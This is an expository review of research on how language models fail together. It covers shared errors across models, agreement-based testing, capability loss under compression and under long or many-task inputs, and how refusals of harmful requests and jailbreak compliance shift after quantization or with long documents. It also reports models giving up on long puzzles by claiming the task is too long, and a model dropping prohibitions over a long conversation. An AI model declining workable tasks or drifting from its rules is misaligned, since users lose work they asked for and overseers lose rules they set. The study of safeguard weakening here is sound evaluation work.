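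One possible reason for the gap is *tail dependence*, a tendency to fail together in the worst cases that is stronger than the average correlation suggests. It is measured by the share of one model's lowest-scoring 1% of questions that are also in a second model's lowest 1%, and by the value this share approaches as the cutoff shrinks to 0.1% and below. In a Gaussian copula, the share approaches zero unless the correlation is perfect. Under that copula, even on the hardest questions, some model in a large enough group will do well enough on the part of its performance it doesn't share with the others to get the answer right.

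Chen argues that tail dependence can't explain the whole gap. A different copula that allows for it, fitted to the same 67 models, still predicted an all-wrong rate of only 2.6%. Chen prefers the explanation that every model fails on a small set of questions, much as a shared cause stops every pump in the beta-factor model. The first copula was accurate for two models, but its predictions fell further short as Chen added more.

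Correlations between pairs of models can't show how many questions all the models get wrong, so those questions have to be counted directly. Suppose three models each get half their questions wrong, and there are four equally common kinds of question. In one case, all three models fail the first kind, and a different single model fails each of the other three. In another case, no model fails the first kind, and a different pair fails each of the other three. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, the same rate as if their errors were independent. But all three models are wrong on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

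The format of a question also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions twice, first as multiple choice and then without the options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed on the same 10 questions. Some of this difference is probably luck, since at least one model in a large group is likely to guess the right letter. A multiple-choice test can therefore make models' failures look less alike than they would be in ordinary use.

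### Voting, and choosing models that differ

Chen also tested majority voting, using all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group on a harder test and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. The groups combined strong models with weak ones, and two weak models can outvote a strong one.

Voting did better among models of similar accuracy. On the harder test, voting among three different models beat voting among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. The size of the gain depended on how Chen divided the data, and on a mathematics test the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

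Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from different models. They asked 15 small open models for quantities that can only be estimated, about 350 times per question, and averaged the answers. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The error would have fallen by at least 74% if the answers to each question had been as likely to be too high as too low.

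For a given question, though, one answer's deviation from the model's average was unrelated to the next answer's. The average itself was wrong, so repeating the question could not correct it. Eckhardt and Lee described this pattern, in which the error depends on the question. Different models also shared much of this error, since the errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59.

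Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces the correlation between their mistakes. In Chen's easier mix, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used models' writing to look for a better predictor of shared errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. Two texts that compress better together than apart have patterns in common. After controlling for length and character frequency, they found that models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Once they controlled for differences in these patterns, differences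 in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. Majority votes among five models chosen by this method gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes among equally capable models. The method needs no answer key to choose the models, but most of the errors remained.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

Testers often have no answer key for the condition they care about. Two results from image recognition once suggested that they could use agreement between models instead. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on a familiar test with their accuracy on changed data, such as newly collected photographs. On a suitably stretched scale, the results often lay close to a straight line. When they did, a model's score on the familiar test predicted its score on the changed data, provided someone had labelled enough of the changed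 data to draw the line.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues removed the need for labels on the new data. They found that where the accuracy line held, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agreed also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester could measure agreement without labels, draw the line from agreement rates on the old and new data, and use it to convert a model's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new.

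The linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and on new data was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides from a hospital not included in training. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between models usually stopped following a line in such cases too, so a tester can treat this as a warning. But these patterns were observed in particular image datasets and may not hold under a new condition or for language models.

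Shared errors are particularly dangerous because two models that make the same mistake agree. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of questions. If a new condition reduces each model's accuracy to 80% and their errors remain independent, agreement falls to 68%, and the tester can see that something has changed. But if the condition also makes them fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 11% instead of 4%, they still agree on exactly 82%, even though each model's error rate has doubled. The correlation between their errors is then 0.44, close to what Chen measured.

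Agreement between two models can be useful even if the models aren't independent, but the tester needs the relationship between agreement and accuracy to stay the same. A condition that acts on both models at once is likely to change that relationship.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that up to 37% of the statements two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made little difference. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and in one version of the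 test it was slightly higher across families.

Letting models discuss their answers can make agreement even less informative. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the team's shared error unchanged.

A tester can find some shared errors without an answer key by checking whether models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false statement with its opposite, such as "61 is more than 72" and "61 is less than 72". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both statements, they share an error. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The tester can be sure of six shared errors. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks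 the same as both being right if the tester has no labels.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false statements among those that two models accepted. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a false statement above a true one 82% of the time. On new datasets this fell to 64–66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester facing a new condition therefore still needs to check by hand some of the answers the models agree on.

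## Compressed models: which abilities are lost first

Compression is a condition that developers impose on purpose, so researchers can apply it in steps and test the same model after each one. Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run or small enough for a laptop. *Pruning* removes some of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, usually by changing them to zero. *Quantization* keeps all the weights but rounds them. A 4-bit copy allows only sixteen values for each weight and takes up about a quarter of the original's space, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

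A compressed model may lose only a few points on average, but the average could hide a large loss in one ability. To look for a pattern in these losses, Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Three were real compression methods: Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune, and GPTQ, which quantizes. These methods use sample text to limit the damage. The other four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers.

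The 16 tasks included adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and answering questions from nine public benchmarks. Each task came in four formats: choosing among options, writing the bare answer, putting the answer in JSON (a format for structured data), and writing the answer twice, separated by a comma. Wang and Bagci preregistered their main predictions, recording each one with a threshold for success before running the test.

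### One severity, many fragilities

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare losses, because a model that has lost an ability entirely can still guess. Wang and Bagci therefore use a *chance-corrected score*:

c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ)

Here a₀ is the accuracy before the damage, a is the accuracy after it, and κ (kappa) is the accuracy of guessing. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 85% to 55%, then c = (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.5. The model has lost half of its accuracy above guessing, although its raw accuracy has dropped by only about a third.

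They then fit a model with a single severity:

c = exp(−n h)

The severity h is the same for every task at a given strength of damage, and the fragility n is a property of the task and its format. If a task with n = 1 keeps 70% of its score, then h = −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36, and the formula gives the score for every other task whose fragility is known.

| Severity h | Score kept, n = 0.4 | Score kept, n = 1 | Score kept, n = 2.5 |
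|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 96% | 90% | 77% |
| 0.36 | 87% | 70% | 41% |
| 0.92 | 69% | 40% | 10% |

The abilities show *correlated degradation*, meaning they decline together but at different rates. Wang and Bagci fitted the formula separately to each model and kind of damage. It explained 70% to 93% of the variation in log scores under the compression methods, and 87% to 95% under three of the four kinds of random damage. It fitted the fourth, random layer removal, somewhat less well.

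The formula also shows that a fragile task usually predicts a robust one more precisely than the reverse. If measurement error moved the score on the robust task in the middle row from 87% to 84% or 90%, the prediction for the fragile task would range from 34% to 52%. The same three-point error on the fragile task would move the prediction for the robust one by only about a point either way. A good result on an easy, robust task is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well on the others. Scores on very fragile tasks also become less informative once they reach zero, because further damage can't lower them.

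### What determines the order

Two kinds of random damage to the same model made the tasks fail in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.90. The three compression methods followed that order too, with a median correlation of 0.875. A few extreme tasks don't fully explain this, because the correlation with compression was still 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one. Shuffling the task labels gave a correlation above 0.18 only 5% of the time.

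Quantization methods also tend to harm the same texts. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the errors of 50 pairs of methods had an average correlation of 0.82. A tester can predict a task's average score much more reliably than whether the model will still answer a particular question correctly. In Wang and Bagci's data, the correlation between the questions still answered correctly after two kinds of random damage was only about 0.2 to 0.3, though it was barely higher between two runs of the same kind.

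The best predictor of how early a task failed was its *answer margin* in the uncompressed model, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one, averaged over the task's questions. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. Original accuracy on the task was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so task difficulty alone does not explain the pattern.

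Wang and Bagci offer a short derivation of why the margin should matter. Suppose damage adds a random error of typical size σ to the gap between the right answer and its rival. An answer with margin m survives as long as the error doesn't cancel the margin, so its chance of survival depends only on the ratio m/σ. The one-severity formula requires the loss to split into a part for the task multiplied by a part for the damage. A function of a ratio can split that way only if it is a power:

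n ∝ m^(−β) and h ∝ σ^β

The median estimate of β was 1.95, but estimates for individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. With β = 2, a task with half the margin is four times as fragile. Wang and Bagci worked out this relationship after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

The margin also helps to explain why "knowledge" has no fixed place in the order of loss. Capitals of well-known countries had large margins and were among the last things the models lost, while general knowledge questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, were more fragile than the average task. Arithmetic became more fragile with every extra number in the sum. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), quantization barely changed results on the two easiest levels of a mathematics benchmark but did much more harm on the three harder ones.

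Within a task, facts with rare answers tended to fail first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appeared in Dolma, a large open collection of training text, and looked only at questions the undamaged model had answered correctly. The correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions. It was 0.08 when the answer was a code given in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember it.

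Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, had reported what looks like the opposite. Their compressed models kept a larger share of their accuracy on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about famous ones. Wang and Bagci reply that survival depends on how common the answer is, not how common the subject is. In questions about capitals, the city's frequency predicted survival when they held the country's frequency constant, but the country's frequency did not predict it when they held the city's constant. They also suggest that correct answers about obscure subjects include more default answers that happen to be right, which damaged models favor.

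They did not test this explanation on Wu and colleagues' data. Their objection that Wu and colleagues did not limit the comparison to facts the original model knew also looks incomplete, because Wu and colleagues separately report losses among answers that were right before compression. After a mild form of layer removal, 19% of those answers became wrong for obscure subjects, compared with 38% to 40% for the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. The lucky defaults may still explain the difference, but the disagreement is unresolved.

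Format mattered as much as the task. Under random damage, writing the bare answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from options, writing it in JSON was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice was about eight times as fragile. Most of the added fragility of JSON and of writing the answer twice came from the template. When a model failed to write an answer twice, it could still write it once in 69% of cases. A failure in a strict format is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the answer. Nobody knows why writing an answer twice is harder than writing it in JSON, which has more symbols to get right. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the undamaged model's confidence, and none accounted for the difference.

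### Forecasting the losses

Knowing the order doesn't tell a developer how much accuracy remains. For that, Wang and Bagci needed the severity of each compressed copy, which they estimated from four calibration tasks: two tests of common sense, one of elementary science, and copying a word. They had chosen these from the undamaged models' margins so as to include both robust and fragile tasks. With L = −ln c for each calibration score, the estimate is

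h = (sum of n × L) / (sum of n²)

which gives more weight to the fragile tasks. They took the fragilities from the random damage alone and predicted the accuracy of the other twelve tasks in every format.

Suppose the calibration gives h = 0.36, and another task has four options, an original accuracy of 85% and a fragility of 2.5. The forecast accuracy is 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.41, or about 50%. Assuming that every task keeps 70% of its above-chance accuracy would give a forecast of 67%.

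The median error of these forecasts was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when assuming a uniform decline, and the forecasts were more accurate for all 23 combinations of model and compression method. Using fragilities estimated from other model families worked almost as well, with errors of 12 to 13 points. A developer could therefore test a new compressed model on four tasks and get a rough forecast for the others without first damaging the original in several ways.

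An error of 12 points is still large for someone deciding whether to release a model, and it exceeds the preregistered limit of 0.10. Wang and Bagci note that two runs of the same random damage at the same strength differed by a median of 0.117, so a much smaller error may not be achievable. That comparison is only suggestive, because the compression methods, unlike the random damage, give the same result every time.

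### Where the shared order broke down

Another preregistered prediction failed because of GPTQ. Within a model, the order in which tasks failed under GPTQ resembled the order under random damage, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90. Between models, the median correlation was only 0.095 for GPTQ, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. A developer who has seen which tasks fail first in one model compressed with GPTQ can't assume the same order in another.

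One possible reason is that strong quantization does a different kind of damage than mild quantization. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, compared 4-bit and 2-bit GPTQ copies of a model on factual questions. When a 4-bit copy was wrong, the right answer had usually slipped only a few places down its list of candidates, whereas in 2-bit copies it fell to a rank in the thousands. They then copied the original model's internal activity at the key word into the quantized copies. This restored the right answer at 4 bits but had little effect at 2 bits, where later layers could no longer use the copied activity. Wang and Bagci's settings ran from 4 bits down to 2, so a single severity may have included both kinds of damage.

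But the evidence on GPTQ is also limited, with only six pairs of models to compare and three or four settings for each model. Fragilities borrowed from another model predicted accuracy under GPTQ about as well as under pruning, which would be surprising if the models had nothing in common.

Tasks with long answers did not consistently hold their positions either. Wang and Bagci tested step-by-step mathematics, programming, instruction following and function calling (writing a command for another program) in four models, under noise and under pruning with Wanda. They predicted that at least 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model would hold roughly the same position under both, but only 10 did. Step-by-step mathematics became relatively more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. The one-severity model therefore applies to short answers, and a company that uses a compressed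 model to draft reports or write code would have to test those tasks directly.

Users also get little warning that a model is damaged. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, wrong answers were still fluent and in the requested form, and confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that under mild to moderate compression, models' median confidence in answers that compression had made wrong was about 0.4 to 0.6.

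Wang and Bagci tried to estimate lost accuracy without using questions with known answers. They used three signals, which were the rate of broken templates, how poorly the model predicted a fixed text, and how far its predictions on that text had moved from the original model's. They fitted each signal on seven models and tested it on the eighth. The rate of broken templates explained 38% of the variation in lost accuracy, below the 50% threshold they had set. The other two signals did worse than guessing the average accuracy loss, so someone who receives a compressed model still needs questions with known answers to estimate how much accuracy it has lost.

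### How scoring creates false rankings

Earlier studies often compared a multiple-choice test with a task that requires a written answer. Guessing scores an average of 25% on four-option questions and close to zero on written ones, so a model that has completely lost both abilities can still seem to have kept more of the multiple-choice one.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, concluded that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while reasoning declines. Their raw scores for Llama-3.1-8B show how much depends on the correction. The table compares MMLU, which has four options, with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written answers. Both pruning methods removed half the weights, but the stricter pattern had to remove two out of every four neighboring weights.

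| Compression | MMLU, raw accuracy kept | MMLU, kept after chance correction | GSM8K, accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SparseGPT, any half of the weights | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| Wanda, any half of the weights | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| SparseGPT, two in every four | 46% | 9% | 12% |
| Wanda, two in every four | 45% | 7% | 6% |

After correction, the model in the last row has lost almost all of its knowledge and its mathematics, though from the raw scores it appears to have kept nearly half its knowledge and almost none of its mathematics. In the SparseGPT row above it, correction reverses the ranking of the two abilities. Under milder damage, knowledge still survives better than mathematics after correction, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

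Wang and Bagci audited 20 earlier studies and found 13 rankings they could recompute. In nine of these, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. One reversal was in Du and colleagues' tests of long inputs, where Mistral-7B lost 34 points on GSM8K and 20 on MMLU. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, those losses were 48% of its original GSM8K score and 70% of its original MMLU score.

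Strict formats distort rankings in a similar way. In the function-calling test, 68% of the errors caused by damage were formatting errors, and most of those calls still had the right function and arguments. Strict scoring made the task look 2.3 times as fragile as content scoring did. If the program receiving the command rejects anything malformed, strict scoring measures what matters to the user, but it can't show which ability the model lost.

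The choice of chance correction can also change some results. When Wang and Bagci set the chance level to zero for every written answer, including yes-or-no answers, the shared order and the forecasts still held. But choosing from options was then more robust than writing the answer in only five of eight models, while they had predicted at least seven.

### Refusals and truthfulness after compression

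None of Wang and Bagci's 16 tasks tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. Other researchers have tested this, and refusals don't seem to follow the same severity as performance on the tasks, though truthfulness follows it more closely than refusals do.

In *UniComp*, von Rad and colleagues compared how much performance and reliability each of 17 compressed models kept. Retained performance had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.90 with retained truthfulness, ethics and robustness to altered inputs, but −0.04 with retained safety. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of each model's weights, Llama kept only 40% of its reasoning score but all of its safety score, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept 79% of its reasoning score and 77% of its safety score.

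With 17 models, all made from the same two originals, the true correlation for safety could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45. The safety score also combines refusals of harmful requests with a measure of needless refusals, and changes in the two can cancel out. The result therefore gives a developer no basis for inferring either safety or capability from the other, though it doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

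Truthfulness probably tracks capability because many truthfulness tests ask for facts. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) had models judge simple statements as true or false, and most 4-bit copies did about as well as the originals. One 2-bit method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain statements from 97% to 85%, and another lowered it to 68%. Since guessing gives 50%, the second copy kept only about 39% of the original's accuracy above chance. The first method lowered the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy only from 98% to 97%.

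A quantized model can refuse far fewer harmful requests while the quality of its text seems unchanged. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found this in 9 of 45 quantized copies. Their quality scores improved or fell by less than two points, but their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were made with GPTQ or AWQ, another common 4-bit method. The quality scores mostly measured similarity to reference texts, so a harder test of ability might have revealed some damage. Even so, a developer who relied on such scores would have approved a copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points.

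Kadadekar also reports that each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if quality and safety were unrelated, about 97% of such pairings would split this way among six models by chance.

A compressed model can give fewer safe answers without giving more harmful ones. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that quantizing Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant reduced its safe answers from 93% to zero, but 99.8% of the answers were invalid and none were unsafe. Two other methods, AWQ and GPTQ, left the model's share of safe answers almost unchanged.

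Kaya's experiment gives the clearest reason to treat refusals separately. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training), and its 4-bit copy complied with 35%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content 18% of the time, and its 4-bit copy did so more often, 24% of the time. A third model showed no clear change.

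Kaya then made copies with errors as large as the real rounding errors but in a random pattern. On average, these errors barely changed compliance in either model, although compliance in individual copies moved by several points. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the estimated change in both models. Neither reversed change was statistically clear by itself, but each reversed copy differed clearly from the copy with the real errors. Random damage was a good guide to which tasks compression would harm in Wang and Bagci's tests, but for refusals the particular pattern of errors mattered, at least in these small models under mild compression.

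A check of general ability can therefore miss the change. When the errors were half their real size, Llama complied 5.8 percentage points less often, but its predictions of ordinary text barely changed. Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit copy or in the copies made with Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. Q4_K_M also had little effect on refusals in Kadadekar's tests. But nothing Kaya measured predicted which 4-bit copies would change, so a developer has to compare each copy's refusals with the original's.

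## Models given long inputs or many tasks at once

An uncompressed model can also fail when a request is very long, like the supply contract, or contains many tasks, like a list of thirty questions about the contract. The two conditions usually occur together, since a longer list takes more words. To predict what else will fail, a tester has to find out which condition caused the failure.

### Separating length from the number of tasks

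In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models batches of 2 to 2,000 easy items, using only items that every model had got right one at a time. In one task, the models had to judge whether each film review was positive and report how many were. Success rates declined slowly at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items, and were below 20% for every model at 2,000.

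The researchers then added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from 136 tokens to 326. Success barely changed when the number of items stayed the same. In a wider set of batches, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. Among batches with equal numbers of items, the correlation with length was close to zero. Du and colleagues had found that filler alone can lower scores, but in these tasks the number of items mattered more. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a similar result at a fixed input length. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to track to below 5% with 46.

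Part of the decline in Chen and colleagues' batches comes simply from having more items, because one mistake is usually enough to make a total wrong. A model that handles each item correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, would get every item right in 82% of batches of 200 but only 14% of batches of 2,000. The same applies to a test in Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), where none of five models ever followed every rule in a prompt once there were 80 rules. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. So neither result proves that models handle each item or rule worse when there are more of them.

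The clustering of errors is better evidence. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer to each item as well as the total, Grok 4 Fast's failed batches contained an average of 117 wrong items, while MiniMax M2.5's contained about six. Rare, independent errors would be spread thinly over many batches, so more than a hundred in one batch suggests that something went wrong with the batch as a whole.

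When jobs depend on one another, an early mistake may cause later failures. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents did worse on tasks that required longer chains of dependent repairs, even among runs with inputs of similar length. Early mistakes could explain this decline, so it doesn't show that the later repairs were harder in themselves.

### A shrinking share of reasoning

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by combining unrelated questions and scoring each one separately. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions the model had answered correctly in all three attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 questions from the same dataset into one prompt. They also measured accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs, so that lucky successes during selection would not make accuracy appear to decline later.

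Accuracy fell on every dataset except two whose questions need little reasoning. Claude Opus 5's accuracy dropped by about 7 percentage points when it answered ten graduate-level science questions together. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available space, so the models were not running out of room.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that models have an implicit thinking budget, which they spread too thinly. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. By giving each question a tag, the researchers could count the reasoning tokens that the seven open models spent on it. If T(k) is the number spent on a question in a prompt with k questions, then approximately

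T(k) / T(1) = k^m

where m is negative and depends on the model and dataset. Its median was −0.54. The table shows what the formula gives for that value and for the typical values of two models.

| Questions in the prompt | Reasoning kept per question, Qwen3.8 27B (m = −0.15) | Median (m = −0.54) | R1 Llama 8B (m = −0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 55% | 47% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 13% |

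Questions that normally received long reasoning had it shortened by about the same proportion as other questions, but their accuracy fell more. Suppose one question normally gets 2,000 tokens and needs 400, while another gets 6,000 and needs 4,000. With ten questions and the median m, they would get about 580 and 1,730 tokens, so only the second would fail. This resembles the one-severity model of compression, which has one number for the condition and a separate fragility for each task.

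To test the explanation, the researchers gave models single questions and cut off the reasoning at roughly the length it had in the combined prompt. Accuracy again fell most on questions that normally needed long reasoning, although the cutoff lowered accuracy more than combining the questions did. So shorter reasoning is enough to produce the pattern, but it may not be the only cause. In OLMo 3 7B, combining questions shortened reasoning at similar rates after each of three training stages, but it lowered accuracy much less after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning. Long reasoning may also be partly a sign that the model finds a question hard. The three-attempt filter wouldn't remove all such questions, because one that the model solves 80% of the time would pass about half the time. Li and colleagues don't know why models shorten their reasoning when questions are combined.

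### Whose failures predict whose

Li and colleagues then checked whether the same questions lost accuracy at each prompt size. Within one model, the drops at different sizes had an average correlation of 0.81, so the drops at one size account for about two-thirds (0.81 squared) of the variation in the drops at another. If the office assistant can answer a question alone but gets it wrong in a list of six, the company should expect trouble with that question in a list of ten, and can ask it in a separate prompt.

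The correlation between different models was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Another model's list of fragile questions is therefore almost useless, and its successes offer little reassurance. Models trained by the same recipe, such as Qwen3 8B and 14B, had a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 31%. A tester can use a closely related model's failures to decide which questions to try first, but still has to test the model in use.

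All three figures include a correction for measurement noise, so they estimate what a tester would find with a very large number of trials. If half the variation in each set of measured drops were noise, a true correlation of 0.81 would appear as about 0.41 without the correction. The correction can be unreliable when there is little data. For two of OLMo's training stages, it gave a correlation of 1.03 ± 0.35, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

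The weak agreement between models doesn't contradict the shared order of failure that Wang and Bagci found under compression. Wang and Bagci compared averages for whole kinds of task, while Li and colleagues compared individual questions. Two models could both start getting long sums wrong before capital cities, but still differ in which sums they get wrong first.

Li and colleagues used the stability within a model to group questions, putting robust ones into large prompts and fragile ones into small prompts or prompts of their own. This reduced the number of tokens by an average of 43% without lowering accuracy. For Claude Opus 5, grouping by measured fragility reduced tokens by 24% and accuracy by 0.4 points. When they predicted fragility from the wording of the questions, they saved almost no tokens and accuracy fell by 2 points.

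### Losing one's place, misapplying rules and misfiring

A low score under load can also hide different kinds of error in the same answer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, asked models to copy out a text of random words while applying rules that replaced certain words with others. He varied the length of the text, the number of rules and the share of words that needed replacing. He then aligned each answer with the correct one, much as biologists align DNA sequences, to distinguish three errors:

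- losing one's place, by skipping, repeating or cutting off part of the text;
- keeping one's place but failing to make a required replacement correctly;
- a *misfire*, in which the model applies a replacement to a word that no rule concerned.

If S is the share of positions where the model keeps its place, p the share of words that need replacing, H the probability of replacing such a word correctly and F the probability of a misfire on any other word, then

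P(word is correct) = S × [pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

In one large set of answers from GPT-4o mini, S was 0.67, H was 0.95 and F was 0.007. Most of the errors came from the model losing its place. In Kutomanov's earlier line-by-line scoring of the same answers, at most 16% of the failures were wrong replacements made in the right place. Someone who saw only the missing replacements would have concluded that the model was bad at following rules and expected it to fail at short tasks with rules too.

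One kind of error is a poor guide to the others when comparing models. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni could handle about 34 rules before its chance of a correct replacement fell to 50%, the second-highest figure among seven models. But as answers grew longer, that chance fell to 50% at about 840 words, the second-shortest length. By extrapolation, the model would keep its place in the text for about 29,000 words.

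A heavier load can make one error more common and another rarer. As the share of words to be replaced rose from its lowest level to 100%, all seven models lost their place more often. The odds of a wrong replacement rose by a factor of 69 in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni but fell by a factor of 78 in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

It is harder to tell whether the errors occur together within an answer. In a subset of GPT-4o mini's answers that had kept their line structure, 66% of those with wrongly changed words had no failed replacements. We would need the same figure for answers without wrongly changed words to know whether one error predicts the other. Kutomanov fitted a separate statistical model to each kind of error, which shows how each responds to load but not how often they occur together at a given load.

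Failures clearly accumulate at the heaviest loads. About a third of the requests to GPT-4o mini came from combinations of settings at which every answer lost the structure of the text. Those requests produced 80% of the failures to keep place and to apply rules, and 54% of the misfires. Some of this may be because longer texts offer more chances for every kind of error.

### Capability and safety on long inputs

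Comparisons between abilities on long inputs also need the correction for guessing. After this correction, Mistral-7B's loss was larger on MMLU (70%) than in mathematics (48%), the reverse of the uncorrected ranking. Wang and Bagci's percentages imply that its MMLU score began only about 29 points above guessing, so a drop of 20 points removed most of its measurable ability.

In a long conversation, a model can stop following some instructions while still following others. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Gamage in which Mistral Large 3 obeyed 73% of its prohibitions at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but still performed every required action. A company that checked only whether its assistant still added a required disclaimer would not notice that the assistant had started to discuss forbidden subjects.

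A model can fail to recall facts from a long document without inventing any. Eliav asked models about a fictional world described in up to 512,000 tokens. Recall was nearly perfect up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. In 5,760 questions about facts that the document did not contain, the models never made one up. Near the limit of what each model could handle, the rate at which it declined to answer rose from zero to between 79% and 90%.

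That kind of refusal has little to do with safety and may not reflect inability. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models a puzzle whose solution can take thousands of moves but fits within the models' limits. The researchers separated wrong attempts from cases where a model stopped and wrote that the task was too long. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Fine-tuning on solutions without such statements reduced giving up by more than half.

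A model that copes with extra text may still fail to recognize a bad question. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled added context that made GPT-4o mini fail. But all four models tested did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, usually by calculating an answer anyway.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on harmful requests with and without a long document on a related subject. All 16 gave fewer safe responses with the document. Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate fell from 74% to 13%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 90% to 78%. The scoring was stricter with the document, because a model had to respond safely both when the request came before it and when it came after. If those two responses were independent, the stricter scoring alone would lower Haiku's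 rate to about 81%, but Llama's only to 55%.

Lu and colleagues warn that models that are safe on short prompts are not necessarily safe on long ones. Their figures support this mainly for open models. The correlation between short-prompt and long-prompt safety rates is about 0.2 among the eight open models but 0.93 among the eight closed ones. Even for closed models, a good rank on short prompts doesn't show how far the safety rate will fall on long ones. GPT-4 Turbo ranked third among the closed models without the document, but its rate fell by 36 points with it.

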